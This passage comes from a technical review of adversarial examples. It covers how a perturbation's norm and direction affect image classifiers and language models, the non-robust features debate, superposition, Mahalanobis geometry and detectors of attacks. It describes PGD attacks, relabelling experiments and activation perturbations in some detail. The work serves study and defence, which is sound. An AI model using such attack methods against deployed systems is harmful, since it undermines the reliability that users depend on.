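Soleymani and colleagues attribute the difference to normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values and can amplify directions that were absent from the original image. They prove that this amplification grows exponentially with depth for specially constructed inputs and weights, but their random pairs of nearby inputs did not show the same growth. Row and column noise also did considerable damage, though it often left the number of significant patterns in the image unchanged or lowered it, so an increase in that number cannot be the whole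 explanation.

### Matched norms inside language models

Experimenters can also perturb a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers pass to one another. This lets them match norms precisely and choose directions that no change to the input would produce exactly.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. For both versions of each question, they recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, in layer 54 of 64. They subtracted the reworded version's activations from the original's, added half of this difference to the reworded version's activations, and compared the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same norm.

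| Vector added, equal norm | Wrong answers corrected | Mean change in the correct answer's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half the difference from the clean state | 51.4% | +2.153 |
| Random | 2.78% | +0.013 |
| Random, at right angles to the difference | 1.56% | −0.005 |

The test covered 72 failures, with eight draws of each random control and norms matched to within 0.1%. It shows that direction matters greatly for repairing errors, which is not quite the same as causing them. Each correction also came from the clean version of the same question, so the directed vector contained information that the random controls lacked.

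Hu and colleagues ran a stricter control on new questions, perturbing one component of the same layer. The vector from each question's own clean version corrected 16 of 37 failures. Vectors from other questions with the same correct answer letter corrected 10 of 148, and random vectors corrected none of 148. A direction that helps with one question therefore need not help with another.

The size of the change mattered too. On a larger set of 187 failures, removing a quarter of the difference from the clean state corrected 17.6% of the answers, removing half corrected 51.3%, and removing all corrected 80.7%. Hu and colleagues also enlarged the difference for rewordings that the model had answered correctly. Enlarging it by a quarter caused errors in 4.8% of them, and enlarging it by half caused errors in 9.63%.

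Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared two other kinds of change to the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model. One rotated the activations in a random direction while keeping their length, and the other rescaled them while keeping their direction. The two perturbations had equal ℓ2 norms. The activations themselves had norms of about 15 to 25.

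| Norm of the perturbation | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The ratio shrinks because both changes eventually disrupt the model almost completely. The order also reverses on subject–verb agreement, where rescaling at a norm of 5 lowered the model's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation lowered it by only 1.6. Which of two equal perturbations does more harm can thus depend on the output measured. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with another type of normalization. Their rotations were random, so the study does not show how much an attacker could gain.

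Work on steering, which adds vectors to activations to change what a model writes, supports the same conclusion. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found, across seven language models, that an activation's direction carries most of the information about a concept. Norm still affected how well the models wrote. At high steering strengths, modestly increasing the activation's norm lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

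### Errors under larger random noise

Many of these comparisons are between a small computed perturbation and random noise of similar size. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use much larger noise, and their conclusion seems to favour the norm. They argue that random noise sometimes lands in a region of errors, and that an attack finds the nearest part of that same region. In the slices of image space that they plotted, errors found by PGD differed from those found by noise only in being closer to the clean image.

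Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel causes a linear classifier to err with probability μ on some image. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical ℓ2 norm of σ√d, which is 5.54 for d = 3,072. A 1% error rate under noise of norm 5.54 therefore implies an adversarial perturbation more than 20 times smaller.

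The formula follows from the geometry of the linear example. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the decision boundary affects the label, and it contributes very little of the norm. This component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.23 in 1% of draws, and the classifier errs on those draws.

Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how closely a region of given probability must approach the rest of a Gaussian distribution. If μ is below one half, then

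median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

A flat boundary achieves equality, so noisy images are as far from errors as they can be at a given error rate. With the same numbers as before, at least half of all noisy images must lie within 0.23 of an error.

This bound applies to noisy images and does not guarantee an error near the clean one. A classifier could err on every input more than 5.71 from the clean image and on no other. About 1% of noisy images would then fall in the error region, and most of the others would be close to it, but no perturbation of the clean image smaller than 5.71 would cause an error.

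For clean images, the evidence is experimental. Ford and colleagues measured, for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the noise level that caused 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise with a norm of about 31.4 caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the noise errors for one class did not show how close the nearest error was.

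Training can also change the relationship between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Training on Gaussian noise and training on attacks each improved both, but each helped more against the kind of perturbation used in training. One adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small attacks but not to noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network violates the linear approximation.

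Their account is a strong objection to the idea that adversarial perturbations exploit a defect that random noise never touches. It shows that poor alignment offers limited protection, but not that norm alone determines the effect, because the formula depends on most of the noise pointing in harmless directions. Random noise can cause errors without any attacker if it is large enough or happens to suit a model's weaknesses. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a robot-control model failed 48.46% of the time under Gaussian noise and 84.87% of the time under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

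Random directions can also affect language models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo towards and away from one category of story event. At a steering strength of 16, a random direction lowered the category's share by 6.6 percentage points. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, raising the share by 23.7 points or lowering it by 17.8 points relative to the random direction.

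The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on both its norm and its alignment. In a linear model, a perturbation at right angles to the weights has no effect at any norm. Otherwise, the better aligned a perturbation is, the smaller the norm an attacker needs for the same effect. In the linear example, moving the score by 10 takes an ℓ2 norm of only 0.18 with perfect alignment, or about 10 with the alignment of typical random noise.

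## Structure as non-robust features

In the linear example, a perturbation changed the label because it lined up with the model's weights. That doesn't explain why training produces weights that tiny changes can exploit, or why separately trained models often share the weakness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the sensitive directions are patterns that actually predict the label. A model trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, including patterns too faint for people to see, which an attacker can reverse. If they are right, a perturbation that makes a model classify a bird as a cat contains some of the patterns the model uses to recognise real cats.

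### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. E stands for the average over labelled images.
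- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the budget, so that E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The minimum runs over all allowed δ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, while an attacker can push the average in the second below zero.

For a linear feature, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits the usefulness that remains under attack into two terms. Let f(x) = a · x / s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a · x over the data. Then

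usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖* / s,

where ‖a‖* is the largest change in a · x that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause. A feature is fragile if an attacker can move it a long way compared with how much it varies naturally.

Suppose photographs of dogs (+1) and cats (−1) have 3,072 values each and differ in two ways. Dog photographs are on average 0.2 brighter than the overall mean and cat photographs 0.2 darker, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. Dog photographs also contain a faint fixed pattern that raises half the values by 1/255 and lowers the other half by 1/255, and cat photographs contain its reverse. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker may change each value by up to 2/255.

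| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.89 | 0.86 | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Faint pattern | 0.91 | −0.91 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

Training for accuracy favors using the faint pattern, because it is slightly the better predictor of the label. The attacker subtracts this pattern twice from the dog photograph, which then contains the cat version at its natural strength.

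Each value reveals little about the pattern, which becomes useful only when a model adds up thousands of values. Goh built features the same way from CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. None of the basic patterns in those images was both useful and fragile, but combining many weak, fragile ones produced a feature that was both.

### Training on relabelled attacks

To find out whether real perturbations contain class information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new model on images whose only correct link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the experiment had five steps:

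1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on the normal training set.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, every bird has the target "cat" and every cat has the target "deer".
3. Perturb the image with PGD until the classifier returns t, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation within 0.5.
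4. Label the perturbed image t. To a person, it is still a bird, and the label "cat" is simply wrong.
5. Train a new model from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones such as "dog" and "fish".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
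|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacks with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacks with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had been specific to the first classifier, the new model could not have learned from them how to recognise clean images. With random targets, the visible content of a training image is unrelated to its label, so accuracy would have stayed near 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets it would have been lower still, because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label, and a model that learned from it would call clean birds "cat". The model trained with fixed targets gave the shifted label for 16.2% of clean images but the correct one for 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats from perturbed birds.

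A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also computed the perturbations on a classifier that had been adversarially trained, so such small changes rarely alter its answers. The new model's accuracy then fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed case, it gave the shifted label for 65.5% of clean images, as expected if it could learn only from the images' visible content.

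The explanation also accounts for transfer between models, since networks trained separately should find many of the same faint patterns if those patterns belong to the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that had learned most from those images. They interpret the shared directions behind universal perturbations in the same way.

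In a second experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image x, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same internal activations as x in an adversarially trained classifier, then gave it x's label. An ordinary network trained on the adjusted images classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images scored 95.3% and 4.5%, so the fragility of ordinary models depends at least partly on the data.

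### Objections and replies

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a perturbation can fool a model without containing anything useful. Its attack modifies PGD so that each step pushes the target model towards class t while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same task, at the correct label. The table compares standard PGD with this modified version on CIFAR-10. "Transfer" is the share of attacks that made a newly trained network return the same wrong class, and the last two columns describe networks trained on relabelled attacks with fixed targets.

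| Attack and budget | Success on the target | Transfer | Correct label on clean images | Shifted label on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Within the same budgets, both attacks almost always fooled the classifier they attacked, but a new network learned about the target class only from PGD's perturbations. Nakkiran calls the other attack's perturbations bugs, meaning quirks of one classifier rather than properties of the data.

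Bugs can also arise where the data have no fragile direction. Nakkiran generated images that were entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), added noise of up to 0.1 to each value, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear rule separates the two kinds even if an attacker changes every value by 0.9. A ResNet18 that had memorised 10,000 of these images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost all test images after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

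In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that removing the bugs would not be enough to stop attacks, which could still reverse useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between models, and that a model trained on them does not learn to generalize. This strengthens the link they had drawn between transferability and useful features.

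The new model's accuracy may also come partly from leakage, a possibility Goh (2019) tests in *Robust Feature Leakage*. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the labels, but an attack towards "cat" may make an image slightly more catlike in visible ways, and a new model could learn from that correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 63.3% for the full network. With fixed targets it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leakage there.

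The 23.5% is a lower bound, because a more complex robust model might extract more. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target version to deal with this problem, since a small perturbation cannot make a robust feature that points to the wrong label point to the right one. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although it is the lower of the two versions' results.

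They also argue that models can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, because their fixed-target model gave the correct label more often than the shifted label. This result depends on the attack. With Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version of PGD, the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the perturbation.

Eric Wallace suggested that the relabelled images might work by distillation, passing on what the first model had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description if it means passing on features rather than weights, since the effect also appears when the two models have different architectures. If the first model's features did not generalise, a model that copied them would not generalise either, so the new model's accuracy on clean images still implies that the first model used patterns that predict real labels.

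The definition of a non-robust feature has held up less well than the experiment. Nakkiran considers it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one could take a perfectly robust detector of cat ears and reverse its output only on images that never occur naturally but lie close to real ones. Goh found the related flaw that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also fits the definition.

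Engstrom and colleagues concede Goh's point about the theory but say the fixed-target experiment excludes such mixtures. If a feature were a mixture, an attack would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would still point to the wrong label, so the new model would fail on clean images. The experiment is therefore a stricter test for non-robust features than the formula. By this test, a perturbation contains class information if a new model can learn the class from it.

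Later researchers have examined how separate and how useful these features are. Springer and colleagues argued in 2021 that robust and non-robust features may be entangled, which would make it hard to remove or inspect one kind without affecting the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features that help in ordinary supervised training are of little use to methods that learn without labels. Non-robust features may therefore be useful only to particular kinds of learner, which narrows the claim that they are useful but doesn't overturn the relabelling result.

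### Why a perturbation can contain class information

For small networks, mathematicians can derive what a perturbation contains. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence on two classes. They assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them have much in common. Under this condition the decision boundary is linear, and the strongest perturbation towards class t (+1 or −1) is

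δ = ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖,

where the sum runs over the training images xₖ with labels yₖ and positive weights λₖ. The perturbation is a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted. It looks like noise because it averages so many images.

Kumano and colleagues then analyse a second network trained on images with these perturbations and random labels. Its decision rule is the sum of an image term, which comes from the mislabelled images, and a perturbation term, which has the same sign as the original network's rule. Because the labels are random, the contributions of the images largely cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. For a test image weakly related to all N training images, the perturbation term eventually exceeds the image term as N grows. If a test image closely resembles a few training images, their wrong labels can determine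 the prediction instead.

The result also holds for perturbations of only a few pixels, and for perturbations added to pure noise. In the second case, the new network classifies natural images correctly without having trained on any.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the orthogonality condition and allow any data distribution and any budget, but they require the network's width to grow at least as the square of the number of inputs. A perturbation computed in a single gradient step is then a bounded remainder plus a sum of training images, weighted according to their similarity to the image under attack. The second network agrees with the first on inputs far enough from the decision boundaries, if the leading terms of the two networks' rules have the same sign there. In experiments with random Gaussian data, a width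 of about 100 was enough.

Both papers cover only two classes and shallow networks, and the first explicitly leaves aside whether the class features in a perturbation are robust or non-robust. This matters for Goh's objection because a faint blend of training images contains their visible shapes as well as their fine patterns. The proofs explain how a network can learn a class from perturbations, but most of the evidence that it does so through non-robust features still comes from the fixed-target experiment.

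### Features that share neurons

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so several features share the same neurons. "Feature" here means a direction in the network's activations, rather than a function of the image as in Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates or suppresses others. On natural inputs, few features are active at once, so this interference stays small.

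An attacker can combine small amounts of interference from many features. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, without changing the target itself. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that perturbations look like noise because the features involved have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. They also propose that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another.

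Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped at one arrangement. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could measure superposition only indirectly and couldn't change it, so the ResNet18 results don't show that superposition makes large networks vulnerable.

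Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the angles between its features, then compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two attacks was 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, and so no need for superposition, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

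They also varied the correlations in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the inputs raised transfer to 33%. A correlation pattern across all classes forced the networks into almost the same arrangement and raised transfer to 98%.

This partly reconciles the two sides of the debate. All of these attacks exploit interference, but whether they resemble Nakkiran's bugs or PGD's transferable perturbations depends on how tightly the data constrain the arrangement of features. Stevinson and colleagues did not train new models on the perturbations, so the parallel extends to transfer between models but not to whether a new model can learn from the perturbations. In their account, robustness is a property of the representation, since the same feature can be robust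 in one network and brittle in another.

The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and used the overlaps between its class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

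Standard attacks carry information about the target class, although attacks without this information also exist. Researchers still disagree about how much of the vulnerability comes from the data and how much from the way networks store features.

### Conflict between features as a sign of attack

Clean images also contain non-robust features, which is why models learn them, so a detector can't identify an attack just by finding them. In the dog and cat example, an attacked dog photograph contains the cat pattern at exactly the strength found in real cat photographs. If the two animals are equally common and equally often attacked, the strength of the pattern has the same distribution in clean and attacked images, and any score based on the pattern alone would have an AUROC of 0.5.

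The conflict between its pattern and its brightness distinguishes the attacked photograph, as neither feature is unusual by itself. Suppose a detector guesses the animal once from each feature and flags the image if the guesses differ. They differ on 96.3% of attacked photographs and, through ordinary variation, on 3.7% of clean ones.

To apply this to real images, a detector needs a reading of the visible content that the attack has not corrupted. An adversarially trained classifier could supply one, and the detector could compare it with an ordinary classifier and flag images on which the two disagree. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues report that their ordinary classifier is right on 95.3% of clean images and their robust one on 90.8%, so the two disagree on between 4.4% and 13.9% of clean images. This false positive rate would be too high for many uses. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, attacks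 reduce the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero, while the robust one is still right on 70.9% of images when attacked directly. The detector should therefore catch at least about 71% of attacks aimed only at the ordinary classifier, but it would work only to the extent that the robust classifier does.

A residual can also expose the conflict, depending on what the autoencoder reconstructs. If it reproduces only the brightness of the example photographs, the faint pattern ends up in every residual, and an attacked dog's residual contains the same pattern as a clean cat's. If it has learned which pattern normally accompanies each brightness, it fills in the dog pattern for a bright photograph. The pattern then cancels in clean residuals and appears at twice its natural strength in attacked ones. A score that measured the pattern in the residual would shift by 4.3 standard deviations, while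 the residual's ℓ2 norm would rise by only 0.3%. NoiSec passes the residual through the target model, which is one way to look for such a pattern without knowing it in advance.

Attackers may also overshoot. In the example, an attack that used its full budget of 8/255 would leave the cat pattern at seven times its natural strength, and a detector could flag that without considering the visible content. Stevinson and colleagues expect another kind of excess, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations that attacks on superposition need.

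Gorton and Lewis measured something close to this in ResNet18, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In the last of the four stages, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. If the counts roughly follow bell curves, the reported standard errors imply an AUROC above 0.99 for PGD but only about 0.53 for FGSM. In the first stage, where the averages were 33 for clean images and 42 for both attacks, the same calculation gives about 0.91 for each. Gorton and Lewis were not building a detector and did not count the features that benign noise of equal norm would activate, so the extra features could be a sign of any disturbance.

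A one-class detector, which is trained only on normal data, may not learn the patterns it needs. Lau and colleagues (2024) found in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* that small one-class models do learn non-robust features, but that these features do not always help with the task. Such a detector can have the weaknesses of an ordinary classifier but lack the class information that would reveal a conflict.

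Bugs pose a different problem, because a bug may affect only the model for which the attacker computed it. At most 1.7% of Nakkiran's perturbations transferred, so a detector that examined them with another network would find almost no trace of the target class. It would have to use the target model itself to detect their effect.

Comparing two networks' answers has the opposite weakness. It would detect nearly all of Nakkiran's attacks, because the second network would rarely return the attacker's chosen class. But it would miss most ordinary PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, because 82.5% of them led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer.

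## Structure as distance under a different metric

A score for the faint cat pattern reveals the attack on the dog photograph much more clearly than the residual's ℓ2 norm does, because the score measures the change along that pattern relative to how little clean residuals vary along it.

The Mahalanobis distance makes this comparison in every direction at once. If the data have covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis length of a perturbation δ is

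√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each input value, and the other entries describe how pairs of values vary together. If the values are uncorrelated, the formula divides the change in each value by that value's standard deviation and takes the ℓ2 norm of the results.

This length is a norm in the mathematical sense, but shuffling the values of δ can change it, because it gives more weight to changes in values that normally vary little. A score based on it therefore depends on structure even though it is a norm, so the contrast between norm and structure is partly a choice of metric, the rule for measuring distance.

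### Two equally useful features

Ilyas and colleagues used this distance to analyse a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The learner picks the μ and Σ that make the training data most probable, then classifies a new input x as sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). This is a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ.

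Take two uncorrelated features with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in class +1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Weight in the classifier | 1 | 10 |
| Change that takes the class mean to the decision boundary | 2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis length of that change | 2 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis length of a change of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

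The two features are equally useful and together give an accuracy of 92.1%, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget will concentrate on the second, where a tenth of the change has the same effect. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.199 from the class mean, almost entirely along the second feature. Under the Mahalanobis distance, neither feature has this advantage. The shortest path to the boundary then goes straight to the midpoint between the classes, and its ℓ2 norm is about 1.

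*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of model and uses μᵀΣ⁻¹μ to measure how easily a feature separates the classes. This value is 1 for each feature here. The paper's formulas show that the best attack depends on the attacker's norm. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, whereas an ℓ∞ attack moves both features equally. If both attacks have an ℓ2 norm of 0.141, the ℓ2 attack lowers the classifier's score by 1.42 and the ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 1.10.

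### Vulnerability as a mismatch between metrics

Ilyas and colleagues turned this geometry into a theorem. Its attacker may use a perturbation of any size but pays a price for its ℓ2 norm, and tries to make each input as improbable as possible under the Gaussian for its own class. The resulting rise in the loss is

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d.

- C is the price of a perturbation. It must exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance, or the attacker could gain without limit.
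- (CΣ − I)⁻¹ describes the attack. Multiplying an input's deviation from its class mean by this matrix gives the perturbation.
- I is the identity matrix, which keeps the original deviation in the sum.
- tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries, one for each of the d features. Subtracting d removes the value without an attack.

The theorem states the perturbation's effect as C‖δ‖₂, but the proof uses the squared norm and drops constant factors. The formula gives the average rise in the squared Mahalanobis distance between an input and its class mean, which is twice the rise in the loss.

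If the features are uncorrelated, a feature with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1. With C = 200, the first feature in the example contributes 0.01 and the second contributes 3. Two features with equal variances and the same total variance would together contribute only 0.04. For a fixed total, equal variances always give the smallest rise, because the Mahalanobis and ℓ2 lengths are then proportional. An attacker can do more damage at a given C when the two metrics differ more.

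The theorem, however, concerns improbable inputs, not wrong labels. The class mean μ does not appear in the formula. With C = 200, the attack moves an input at (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.3), further from the decision boundary, and leaves an input at the class mean unchanged. The link to wrong labels comes from the classifier's weights, which are large for low-variance features if those features also predict the label.

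A second theorem describes training against attacks. The learner still finds the true mean but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. The learned metric thus moves from the Mahalanobis distance towards the ℓ2 norm. In the example, λ = 100 corresponds to perturbations with a root-mean-square ℓ2 norm of 0.063, and gives the following classifier.

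| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Variances the learner uses | 1 and 0.01 | 1.02 and 0.026 |
| Weights | 1 and 10 | 0.98 and 3.8 |
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 0.199 | 0.345 |
| Accuracy without attack | 92.1% | 90.2% |

Robust training makes the learner treat the second feature as noisier than it is. The classifier relies on it less, which reduces accuracy somewhat but forces the attacker to make larger changes.

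### Harmless noise in low-variance directions

The Mahalanobis length separates the two changes of 0.1 in the example, but it also gives high scores to changes that nobody aimed at the model. Noise spread evenly over all directions has an average squared Mahalanobis length of

‖δ‖₂² · tr(Σ⁻¹)/d.

For an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, this is 0.505, which gives a length of 0.71. An equal change to the first feature alone has about a seventh of that length, and an equal change to the second alone has a length of 1. Low-variance directions dominate the sum even though the noise is not concentrated in them.

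The problem is worse with many features. Suppose there are 3,072 equally useful features, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 0.1. As in the earlier linear example, the best ℓ2 attack has about 55 times the effect of typical random noise of the same norm, but its Mahalanobis length is only 1.4 times as great. Random noise with a norm 40% larger would have the same Mahalanobis length as the attack and still have very little effect.

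Some low-variance directions do not affect the label. If the two-feature example had a third feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the same mean in both classes, the classifier would give it a weight of zero. A change of 0.1 in that feature would have a Mahalanobis length of 10 and no effect on the output.

Whitening rotates and rescales data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The Mahalanobis length of a perturbation δ is the ℓ2 norm of the whitened δ. The effect of δ on the classifier still depends on the angle between the whitened δ and the whitened difference between the classes, so perturbations with equal Mahalanobis lengths can differ in effect, just as those with equal ℓ2 norms can.

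### Three senses of structure

Researchers use the word "structure" for at least three properties of a perturbation.

- It may be unusual under the data distribution, changing the input in directions where normal inputs vary little. The Mahalanobis length measures this.
- It may have high gradient alignment, the cosine between the perturbation and the target model's gradient.
- Its values may be correlated across neighbouring pixels, forming patches or stripes. One measure is the average product of neighbouring changes divided by the average squared change, which is 1 for an even brightening and −1 for a checkerboard.

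A perturbation can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, as in a smooth photograph. One model adds the two pixels, and another subtracts one from the other. The two changes below have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

| Change | Mahalanobis length | Effect on the adding model | Effect on the subtracting model |
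|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels up by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One up by 0.1, the other down by 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2 |

The Mahalanobis length depends only on the data, so it is the same whichever model the attacker targets, whereas gradient alignment depends on the model. Here, the change that matters for one model does not matter for the other. The spatially correlated change is the less unusual one, because neighbouring pixels in photographs normally rise and fall together. A detector that scored changes by their correlation would therefore rank these two in the opposite order to one that scored them by how unusual they are.

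In real images the properties often overlap. Goh found that in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, high-frequency patterns, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, were less useful and less robust to ℓ2 attacks than smoother patterns. For these basic patterns, robustness depends on how much the data vary along them. A perturbation made of fine detail therefore tends to be unusual under the data, and a classifier that combines many such patterns will also be sensitive to it.

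The overlap is incomplete even for attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit non-robust features from those that do not directly use them. Nakkiran's perturbations, for example, depended on the target model in a way that patterns in the data do not explain.

*USAD* (2026) measures a model's sensitivity directly. It adds evenly spread Gaussian noise to an input many times, records the model's features for each noisy copy, and computes their covariance matrix. Large eigenvalues of this matrix mark the directions in which the features move easily when the input changes slightly. The method then compares these matrices between two sets of inputs, because adversarial examples are expected to have less stable features. This measure is closer to gradient alignment than to unusualness, although it describes how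 the model behaves around an input, not the direction of the perturbation already in it.

### Whitened pixels

Many structure-based scores first convert the input or residual to another representation, then take a norm or squared norm there. NoiSec does this when it uses feature magnitudes. The conversion determines which sense of structure the score measures.

An early example is the whitening detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). They whitened each image using the covariance of the training data, ordered the coefficients from the highest-variance direction to the lowest, and kept only the last ones, starting at the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The score was the variance of the kept coefficients. If these average about zero, their variance is close to their squared ℓ2 norm divided by their number, so the score is approximately a scaled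 squared Mahalanobis length restricted to the directions where images vary least.

| Dataset | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |

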